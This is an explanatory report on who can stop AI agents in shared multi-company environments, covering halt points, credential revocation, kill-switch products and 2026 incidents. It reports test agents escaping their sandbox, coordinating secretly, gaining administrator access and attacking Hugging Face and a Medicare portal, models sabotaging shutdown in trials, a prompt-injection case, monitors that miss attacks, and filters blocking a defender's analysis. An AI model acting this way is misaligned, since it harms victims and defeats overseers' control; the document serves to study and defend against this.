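# Who may halt AI agents from different companies in a shared environment

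## What does it mean to stop an agent that works among other companies' agents?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it plan steps and carry them out with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a company database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, set prices and negotiate purchases. Some work in places their owners do not control, such as an online marketplace, a payment network or a public website. There they interact with other organisations' agents, which often run on other companies' models. Anyone who wants to stop such an agent has to know which part of it to act on, who controls that part, and whether the law or a contract allows the interference.

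Long before language models, advertising systems bid for space on web pages and trading bots bought and sold shares without a person at the keyboard. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) distinguishes agents from these older systems by how much an observer can foresee. Designers of the older systems fixed the goal and the permitted actions in advance, so an outsider could mostly list what the software might do and how it might fail. An agent picks its tools and intermediate steps while it runs, so nobody can list beforehand every action that a halt might have to interrupt.

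### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a study that the research group Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing the result. The model does the planning. The software around it, which the study splits into a "harness" and a "scaffold" and this report calls the "program", turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The program reaches the outside world through tools, most of which require credentials (passwords and digital keys). All of this runs on servers, and the model and the program often run on different machines controlled by different firms.

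The split between model and program matters for stopping an agent. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model produces only a request, and nothing is sent until the program that holds the mail account acts on it. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark of benign scenarios, the rate of resistance was nearer 16%. As Perez points out, resistance takes effect only if the program carries it out. Whoever controls that program, which is conventional software, can close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes. This argument holds as long as the agent cannot alter those controls.

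Many copies of one agent design can run at once, and an agent may start helper agents. Stopping "the agent" may therefore mean stopping a single running copy or a whole population of copies and helpers.

### Three agents on a marketplace

In a wholesale marketplace for medical supplies, a hospital group might have a buying agent built on a model that vendor A runs, and a distributor might have a selling agent built on vendor B's model. A freight firm might have a logistics agent built on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. The freight firm runs its copy on rented cloud servers.

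The hospitals use 100 cases of sterile gloves a day, and the buying agent keeps enough in stock to cover the quoted delivery time. At a quote of three days, that is 300 cases. Then a road closure pushes the quote to six days, and the agent orders 300 extra. The selling agent treats the jump as rising demand, raises its price and orders more from the factory. The logistics agent reserves trucks for the traffic it expects, which leaves fewer available and pushes the quote to nine days. The buying agent orders another 300 cases. After several rounds, the hospital group has a warehouse full of gloves it does not need, and a small clinic that orders by telephone from the same distributor's wholesaler cannot get any. Every order was within the limits its deployer had set. None of the agents would have placed the later orders if the other two had not reacted to the earlier ones.

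The case is invented, but it is close to current practice. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and freight operators including DHL use agents from HappyRobot to negotiate rates with carriers. Reid and colleagues note that in both cases the other side is still wholly or largely human. Simpler software has also caused harm without a clear culprit. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three sellers, although the algorithms had no way to communicate. For agents built on language models, the evidence of similar price coordination comes from simulations.

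Six kinds of party have a stake in stopping the glove orders:

- **Model provider:** the company that runs or supplies the model. Vendors A and B run theirs. The developer of the open-weight model supplied it and runs nothing for the freight firm.
- **Deployer:** the organisation or person who puts an agent to work and on whose behalf it acts. Here these are the hospital group, the distributor and the freight firm.
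- **Platform operator:** the party that runs the shared environment and decides who may enter it, in this case the marketplace company.
- **Infrastructure operator:** a cloud, network, domain or identity firm whose service an agent needs in order to run or connect. The freight firm's cloud host is one.
- **Public authority:** a regulator, court, ministry or police force with legal powers over any of the others.
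- **Affected third party:** someone an agent harms or threatens who has no contract with its deployer or provider. The clinic is in this position.

A company can hold several of these roles at once. A marketplace that brings in its own buying agents is also their deployer, and Reid and colleagues treat it as one more participant.

### How far one firm's reach extends

How much any of these parties can do alone depends on the rules the agents have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

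Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that passes claims between its own agents sets their permissions, monitors them all and can switch them all off, even if it rents the underlying model from a vendor. Firms can misjudge whether they are still at this level. If a firm builds a customer-service agent to talk to people and a customer sends an agent instead, the firm no longer governs every agent involved.

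Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as in the marketplace. The participants may write these rules together, or a platform may set them as terms of entry. Each firm can still stop its own agents immediately, but it cannot inspect other firms' agents, its records cover only its own systems, and it cannot undo a completed deal without the other side. If the hospital group switches off its buying agent, the distributor's factory orders still stand. The shared framework can partly make up for these limits, since a marketplace can watch prices and orders across all its members, suspend some of them, or pause trading altogether.

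Nobody governs an open environment as a whole. Agents meet on public websites and registries, and a firm can do little more than restrict its own agent, treat every unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile and join voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues conclude that when a failure spreads through services that many agents share, no single operator can halt it, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone. Even withdrawing a credential is difficult without a central issuer in contact with everyone who might check it, because there is no reliable way to tell them it is no longer valid.

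An agent can move from one level to another while it runs. Zenity Labs, a security research group, planted instructions that made an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, set up a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. An agent can also change levels without being attacked. If the logistics agent starts booking trucks on public freight boards, part of its activity falls outside the marketplace's rules, and the marketplace's operator may not know.

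### Kinds of halt

American lawmakers have adopted the phrase "AI kill switch" for ways of handling such cases. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to ongoing harm. In practice, a party that wants an agent to stop can choose among measures that differ greatly in severity.

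| Measure | What it does | On the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Caps the rate at which an agent acts or spends, while it goes on working | The buying agent may place one glove order a week |
| Pausing | Suspends an agent's actions for a time and keeps its place in the task | All trade in gloves stops for two hours |
| Revocation | Withdraws the credentials for an account, tool or service | The logistics agent loses its marketplace login |
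| Quarantine | Cuts contact with others but keeps the agent and its records for inspection | The selling agent can neither send nor receive offers, and its logs stay intact |
| Full halt | Ends every running copy of the agent | The hospital group shuts down the buying agent and any helpers it started |
| Withdrawal of a model | Ends the provider's supply of the model to all customers | Vendor A stops serving the model to the hospital group and everyone else |

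Limiting orders to one a week, the mildest measure, may be enough for the gloves, because the trucks would have time to clear and the quoted delivery time could fall. Reid and colleagues suggest that shared platforms prepare a series of responses, from rate limits up to a pause of the whole system, and trigger them automatically when total activity crosses a threshold. They would keep the thresholds secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But a deployer that does not know the threshold cannot easily tell whether the platform applied it fairly, and they say little about this problem.

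Revocation depends on somebody checking the credential again. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a purchasing agent that has authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its owner corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes the deal above the corrected amount. An agent could also keep using a permission that its owner had removed altogether. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. Either kind can fail when an agent relies on permissions that were checked before the change.

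Quarantine takes longer to arrange than a full halt, but it leaves investigators evidence to examine. That evidence is useful when several agents caused the problem together, because the cause may lie in an exchange of messages, and one company's records contain only part of it.

Withdrawing a model is the broadest measure. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals; according to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality. Customers with no part in the dispute lost the models too. Such harm to agents, users or services that did not cause the problem is collateral disruption, and broader measures tend to cause more of it. Feldgoise and colleagues compare disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a data centre. If vendor A withdrew its model over the gloves, it would also stop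 unrelated agents at banks and airlines.

A narrow halt can also do damage at the wrong moment. Operators of a chemical plant shut it down in a set order, because cutting the power at once may release the pressure or gas they want to contain. Perez sees a similar problem with agents, because a stopped agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. A hospital group that stops its agent halfway through a purchase may have paid for the gloves but have no truck to collect them.

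### Capacity, authority and Perez's four questions

Capacity to halt is the technical means to stop an agent. Authority to halt is the recognised right, under law or contract, to use that means or order its use. Often one party has the capacity and another has the authority. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control the "intervention owner" and note that this party need not be the technology's developer or owner.

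Cutting the power is a good test of the distinction because it seems the surest way to stop an agent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system this way. Cutting the power might also fail technically, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

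Perez examined whether the authority or the capacity to stop a system is more often missing. He had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but did not, what was missing was mostly authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly capacity in cases involving physical harms or agents. These are models' judgements, based on incident reports, about what somebody might have done, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. If the pattern is right, a new legal power to halt agents will achieve little unless someone also builds the means to use it.

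Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a system must specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. These are easy to specify for an escalator. It has a red button that anyone present may press, the danger is in plain view, and judging it takes only ordinary eyesight. Even so, in February 2026 a man was caught in the steps of an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Riders had walked past him, although each of them was able and allowed to stop the escalator.

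With agents, all four answers are open to dispute. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find that American proposals leave unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. On the marketplace, each company can stop only part of the activity. Whoever orders a halt also needs to prove they have the right to do so. Natalie Shapira and colleagues documented an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a marketplace accepted halt requests without checking the sender, any company could get a rival's agent removed.

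The evidence is also hard to recognize, because no single glove order looks wrong. The pattern shows up only if someone looks for it in the marketplace's combined records. The hospital group knows how many gloves it actually uses, and the freight firm knows why its trucks are full. The clinic may be the first to notice a problem, but it has no marketplace account through which to report it.

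## Which parties can stop an agent, and what does each halt leave running?

If vendor A suspends the hospital group's account, the buying agent can't plan any more glove orders. But the program around the model keeps running on the hospital group's server. It is still logged in to the marketplace and may have an order half sent, so someone other than vendor A has to stop the program and any unfinished order.

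Perez lists six points at which a party can halt a running agent. In a note, he adds a seventh, the channel through which agents communicate, because agents in a July 2026 incident coordinated through a shared software repository.

| Point | Usual controller | What a halt achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | The model produces no new output | Instructions it has already issued |
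| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The running copy ends | The model stays available, and the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with its tool calls already sent |
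| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | A firm cannot get the chips | Chips the firm already has |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes off | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |
| Channel between agents | Whoever runs the channel | Agents cannot exchange messages there | Each agent's own work |

One firm usually controls both the model and the servers it runs on. That firm can refuse output to a single customer or cut off every customer by taking the servers offline. The developer of the freight firm's open-weight model can do neither. Only the freight firm and its cloud host can shut down the logistics agent itself, and if the host shuts down the servers, the firm can load the same model on another host's machines.

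Restricting chips or cutting power is a poor way to stop a single agent. Export controls limit who may acquire chips but do not affect chips already in use, although some researchers propose chips that would stop running unless somebody renewed their permission. A power cut may destroy the logs that would show which orders the agent had sent.

Feldgoise and colleagues classify the same interventions by layer of technology, from hardware up to communications links. They treat the network as a separate layer, where an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. They also allow for several parties who can intervene at the same layer, which suits tool interfaces better than Perez's single controller does. For example, the hospital group can take the ordering tool away from its agent, and the marketplace can reject the agent's orders. Rejecting the orders works even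 if nobody at the hospital group is awake, or if the hospital group objects.

Feldgoise and colleagues say the right measure depends on the incident. If a customer of a commercial model is malicious, they suggest filtering internet addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking certain harnesses or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require more coordination and several broader measures at once. Whoever orders the halt must find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Somebody must then verify that the measure worked.

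Closing the channel between agents would do little about the gloves, because the agents reacted to orders and quotes and didn't need messages. The marketplace would have to freeze the quotes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of channel, which would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. A marketplace with this channel could suspend automated orders while hospital staff kept ordering by hand. The separation would be incomplete, because agents can also use web pages meant for people.

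Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so a halt at any of these points must work without the agent's cooperation. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that ordinary software faults in widely used agent frameworks can also let actions take effect after an operator cancels a run or its time limit passes.

### What survives every halt

A halt prevents an agent's next action but cannot reverse one that another system has already recorded. After the buying agent pays the distributor, the bank's records and both firms' accounts show the payment whether or not the agent keeps running. Getting the money back takes a new transaction, usually with the distributor's consent. An email the agent has sent also stays in the recipient's mailbox, and the recipient may already have acted on it.

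Perez counts changes to the deployer's own systems among these lasting effects. If the buying agent has entered 300 incoming cases in the hospital group's stock database, the entry remains until somebody corrects it, and ward managers may plan around it in the meantime. Restoring the database from a backup would remove the entry, but also every genuine entry made since the backup. Chan and colleagues list rollbacks, which are ways to void or undo an agent's actions, as separate infrastructure that somebody would have to build.

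Pending actions, such as a queued order or a scheduled job, are easier to deal with because the party holding them can still cancel them.

### Why a withdrawn permission can stay in use

Agents commonly use access tokens to reach outside services. Under OAuth, the usual standard, an employee of the hospital group approves the buying agent's access, and an authorisation server issues a token, a string of characters that grants certain permissions for a limited time. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the marketplace checks the token and carries out the request without asking the employee again.

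To withdraw that access completely, somebody has to do four things:

1. Revoke the token at the server that issued it. A service that relies on a stored result from an earlier check may keep accepting the token until it expires.
2. Refuse renewals. Long tasks outlast a single token, so programs routinely ask for another.
3. Find and revoke any tokens that the agent has passed on to others.
4. Cancel work that services have already accepted, since they may not check the token again before finishing it.

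*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both the person who delegated authority and the agent that received it. With such a token, the marketplace could block the buying agent without cutting off the employee's own access. Many agents instead act as if they were the user, and a service cannot reliably tell the two apart.

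The third step, revoking permissions passed to sub-agents, is the hardest. An agent that gives part of its task to a sub-agent also has to give it some permissions. It can ask the authorisation server for a token with narrower permissions, which takes longer but lets the server control what it has issued. Newer formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the agent make the narrower token itself, without contacting the issuer. South finds no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of such tokens, and calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved".

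A sub-agent can therefore go on working after the agent that started it has stopped. Engineers have several partial remedies. In the system *xChk* (2026) describes, deleting a parent agent also revokes its descendants and their keys, but only if they are registered there. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses credentials that lapse unless the parent keeps proving it is still running. If the parent had to do so every five minutes, an orphaned sub-agent would lose its access after roughly that long. South suggests limiting the number of actions a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a great deal within an hour. An agent whose token allows only one glove order can do limited damage with it, even if the token is revoked late.

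Another approach keeps credentials away from agents. In designs that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys, an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against what the user has allowed, and performs the action. Stopping an agent's access then means changing one record at the intermediary. However, the intermediary becomes an attractive target for thieves, and a fault there could stop every agent that depends on it.

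### The first hour on the marketplace

Suppose vendor A suspends the hospital group's account at minute 0. The buying agent's program has just received a marketplace token valid for 60 minutes. Earlier that day, the program started a sub-agent to look for cheaper gloves. The sub-agent runs on a model from another vendor, C, and uses a narrower token derived from the program's own. The marketplace also has an order for 300 cases in its queue, which it will pass to the distributor at minute 20.

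| Left over at minute 0 | Who can end it, and when | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The buying agent's program | The hospital group or its cloud host, at once | It keeps running and may resend its last instructions |
| The marketplace token | The marketplace, at once | It expires at minute 60, but the program may have renewed it by then |
| The sub-agent on vendor C's model | The hospital group or vendor C, at once. The marketplace can only refuse its token | It loses marketplace access when its token expires, and carries on elsewhere |
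| The queued order | The marketplace, until minute 20. After that, the distributor has to agree | The distributor receives it at minute 20 |

Vendor A made the first halt but cannot end any of the four things that halt left active. The hospital group could shut down the program and the sub-agent within a minute, if someone there knows both exist. The marketplace could revoke the token and delete the order. A complete stop therefore requires two companies before minute 20 and three afterward.

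The first halt may not last either. Some deployers have their programs switch to a second vendor's model when the first stops responding. If the hospital group did this, the buying agent would resume planning on its next request. Even without such a backup, hospital staff might mistake the suspension for an outage and connect another model themselves. Vendor A could reduce that risk by telling the hospital group why it acted.

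It is also hard to know when everything has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the first token and sees the local program exit, but the action still goes ahead because a remote service has already accepted a queued message. Two leading protocols, MCP for connecting models to tools and A2A for communication between agents, do not rule this out. Both treat cancellation as a request, and an acknowledgement does not guarantee that the work has ended.

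Zhu and Wang propose that every service involved install a block at the point where it commits an action, then account for anything it accepted earlier. A coordinator declares the withdrawn authority dead only when all the services' reports agree. If a report is missing, the result stays "indeterminate" however long the coordinator waits. In simulations without outside providers, an action that was already scheduled was accepted in three runs without the blocks and rejected in two runs with them. In practice, the marketplace, vendor C and every other service would have to install the block and report to the coordinator.

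Stopping too much is also a risk. If the sub-agent were also looking for gloves for a second hospital group, deleting it would interrupt legitimate work. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the first group's delegation and keeping the shared agent active while someone else's valid authority supports it. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must then switch explicitly to the second group's authority, or it could use that authority to continue the first group's task.

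### Finding out whose agent it is

The marketplace can look up the hospital group in its member list, but there may be no such list outside the marketplace. If the sub-agent starts emailing small distributors dozens of times an hour, a distributor sees the name on each message and its text, but can't tell which vendor or customer is behind it.

Chan and colleagues argue that existing identifiers are of limited help. A token identifies an agent to one service but cannot connect its activity across several, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and different users may share one. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent a unique ID, which could carry certificates about the agent and a link to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when somebody needs redress. A service could use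 the ID to block the copy causing trouble and leave the others running. But IDs help only if other parties recognise them, and attackers may steal them or use them to pick out valuable targets.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar principle, "traceable identity". It calls for credentials that expire and that an agent cannot transfer. A strict reading would exclude the tokens that agents narrow and pass on by themselves. It also asks organisations to decide what happens to credentials when an agent outlives the user session that authorised it. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that multi-agent controls need.

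A more modest measure is for the firm that operates an agent to sign each web request with a private key and publish the matching public key, so that a website can check who sent the request. The signature identifies the holder of the key, which may be a company with millions of customers. The website then knows whom to contact, but the company still has to find the customer in its own records. An agent that sends unsigned requests may look like any other visitor.

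Logs could supply the missing connection, but no single firm holds all of them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the victim sees an agent's actions while the model vendor has records of the account behind it, and neither can match the two alone. The paper proposes planting a marker for the vendor to find. Suppose an authorised investigator answers one of the sub-agent's emails and includes an unusual reference code. The program passes the email to the model, so the code enters vendor C's logs. The investigator asks vendors to search their logs for the code in the few minutes around that time, and vendor C finds the account. It can then warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend it.

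In Chocron and colleagues' tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly when operators did not try to evade detection. To counter operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, the researchers hide the marker in the content the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. The method still requires a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, and an agent that reads what the investigator sends. It does not cover models that operators run entirely on their own infrastructure, so the freight firm's logistics agent could escape it, although the cloud host would know who rents the servers.

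### Passing a revocation to other firms

Once a firm has identified an agent and withdrawn its access, other services need to be notified. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for sharing security events between systems. The Shared Signals Framework governs how firms send and receive the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a login session, and RISC covers changes to the security of an account. Before these standards, a service that relied on another firm's login system had no standard way to receive notice of a problem after the user had logged in, even though sessions can last days or weeks. Apple, IBM and Okta are among the adopters.

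With these standards, the hospital group's identity provider could notify the marketplace that the buying agent's session is over, and the marketplace could close it without waiting for minute 60. *OpenID CAEP 1.0* explicitly includes "robotic users", so it covers agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets the minimum features for compatible systems in three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with a security policy. An implementation does not have to support all three.

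The signals pass only between parties that have agreed to cooperate. The hospital group can notify the marketplace, but it may have no connection to a public freight board that its sub-agent discovered an hour ago. Vendor A would have to join the arrangement before others could be notified automatically of its suspension at minute 0. A message that a session has ended does not cancel an order already in the queue, so the marketplace would need a separate rule for queued orders.

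South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. A revoked agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other services, and somebody could reactivate it. Removal has to reach every service that lists the agent, and the firm must hand over or close whatever the agent owned. Revocation is probably enough at first for the glove problem, since the hospital group may want its buying agent back within days.

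### What enterprise products can do

Software firms now sell "kill switches" for agents, some more automated than others. Okta, which manages logins for companies, describes its version as a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server, which prevents the agent from obtaining new access tokens. Existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. If the hospital group's Okta server had just issued a 60-minute token, the agent could keep its access for up to an hour after those three steps. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger the switch, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions.

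ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal workflows, demonstrated a kill switch at its conference in May. An employee later told customers that the feature was still a month or two away and listed workarounds. A user can cancel a running workflow from a side panel, without administrator rights. If the agent is stuck, an administrator can end the underlying process. The administrator must also turn off the trigger or the agent's status setting, or the same event could start the agent again. The company also offers a central control panel for pausing or disabling agents.

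Falcon Guardian, software from the security firm CrowdStrike, searches machines for the agents running on them, including ones that staff installed without approval. According to Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, an administrator can use the software's new kill switch to terminate an agent, block it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. The software records each action. The switch covers more of Perez's points than disabling a login does, and the block on restarting addresses the weakness of shutting down a single server. But Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She added that its value depends on how quickly the customer notices a problem and which systems the software covers.

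All three products help a company control agents in its own systems. A hospital group that bought all three could stop its buying agent more reliably, but it would still have to contact the distributor about the selling agent and the marketplace about the queued order.

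## What happened when agents had to be stopped in 2026?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had to stop several hundred agents without knowing whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had started them to test its models' hacking skills and did not know that they had left the test environment.

### Hugging Face in July

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the limits of its models' abilities, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was the model provider, deployer and platform operator, so it had the capacity and the authority to end any run at any time.

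Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, and their data were missing a small part of the agents' messages.

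Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. According to the company's August technical report, in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents exchanging messages through a shared software repository, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

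A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the repository and it failed. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline on July 5, kept its storage for inspection and revoked the agents' credentials. This in effect closed the channel between the agents, but the responders treated the problem as a damaged server because the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The evaluations resumed on July 7. By the next day agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt repository and were back on the internet.

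Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. It closed the entry points, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and informed the police. It needed nobody's permission to do this on its own infrastructure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's reconstruction, dates the agents' last action to 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team cut network access. That was about 58 hours after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers.

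The response could have been quicker. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI-assisted detection with spotting the compromise. But according to noze, several security tools produced warnings during the attack and nothing combined them into a high-priority alert. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

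Hugging Face may not have ended the intrusion entirely on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of two batches of agents stopped early on July 12, but the researchers do not know why. Other agents kept working against Hugging Face until the following afternoon, so the defenders still had to end the intrusion, though it was smaller than the day before.

The agents kept running after they were cut off from Hugging Face. OpenAI's evaluations continued for another six days, during which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face could not have prevented this because it did not know whom to call.

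OpenAI was in touch with Hugging Face during those six days, but as a customer. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They still had no reason to connect the runs with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the same storage account appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI found the source four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and seven days after the intrusion ended. Neither company could have identified it from its own records alone, a problem that Chocron and colleagues try to solve with planted markers.

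Even with full authority, OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find and stop everything that ran on the research model:

| Date | What OpenAI halted |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Any new ExploitGym run |
| July 23 | All reported work with the research model's family |
| July 25 | All training and use of the model and of others derived from it |
| July 29 | One more version from the same family, which responders had missed because it was little used |

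### What else the July halt disrupted

OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but its research was set back considerably. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some of that delay was due to OpenAI's concern about the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. At Hugging Face, engineers rebuilt servers, and the company advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

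OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other companies' services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage. OpenAI had to arrange for files to be removed from a service it did not run. Shutting down only its own machines would have left stolen credentials in an account that outsiders could read.

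While investigating, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. The providers' filters slowed the victim, while the agents were running with reduced safeguards and faced no such limit. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but it does not conclude that providers should drop the filters. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

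The agents also had a crude practice of halting one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that asked the others to hold while it prepared a data transfer, and several waited. Other agents ignored requests to pause. One agent stopped because it concluded that the next step was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. No human had given either agent the right to decide. The agent that resumed, like the one Shapira and colleagues documented shutting itself down for a stranger, acted on an instruction without checking whether the sender had any authority.

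### OpenAI's new shutdown rules

On June 27 the alarm worked and the responders had the power to act, but they saw no need to. OpenAI has since changed its old practice, under which somebody had to make a case for stopping a run. Its monitors check agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page a responder at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

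OpenAI is also defining who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It is building a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company, and another to end a run automatically if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

The recovered logs from July 11, the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, contain 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. If the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, agents working at that pace would perform a few hundred more actions before anyone paused them.

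OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it made this estimate after improving its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had already occurred, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a less encouraging result from Anthropic, which also uses AI to watch for sabotage by its models. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught only eight in all ten trials and missed half in every trial. A rule about what to do within 30 minutes of an alert would not help with those undetected attacks.

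The new rules also give outsiders no more power than they had before. Hugging Face could not have invoked them on July 11, because they apply to OpenAI's staff and alerts.

### The Medicare portal in June

Nobody stopped the agent that entered an Australian government website on June 19, because nobody noticed it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, again without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

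| Date (Canberra time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
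| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI could have ended the run and Services Australia could have taken its portal offline, and both had the right to. But the first record of anyone knowing about the breach is from almost eight weeks later, during a search through billions of old runs. By then the question was how quickly to warn the victim. OpenAI took another four weeks to email Services Australia, which saw the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

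The delays mattered even though there was no longer an agent to halt, because anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it until Services Australia knew about it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

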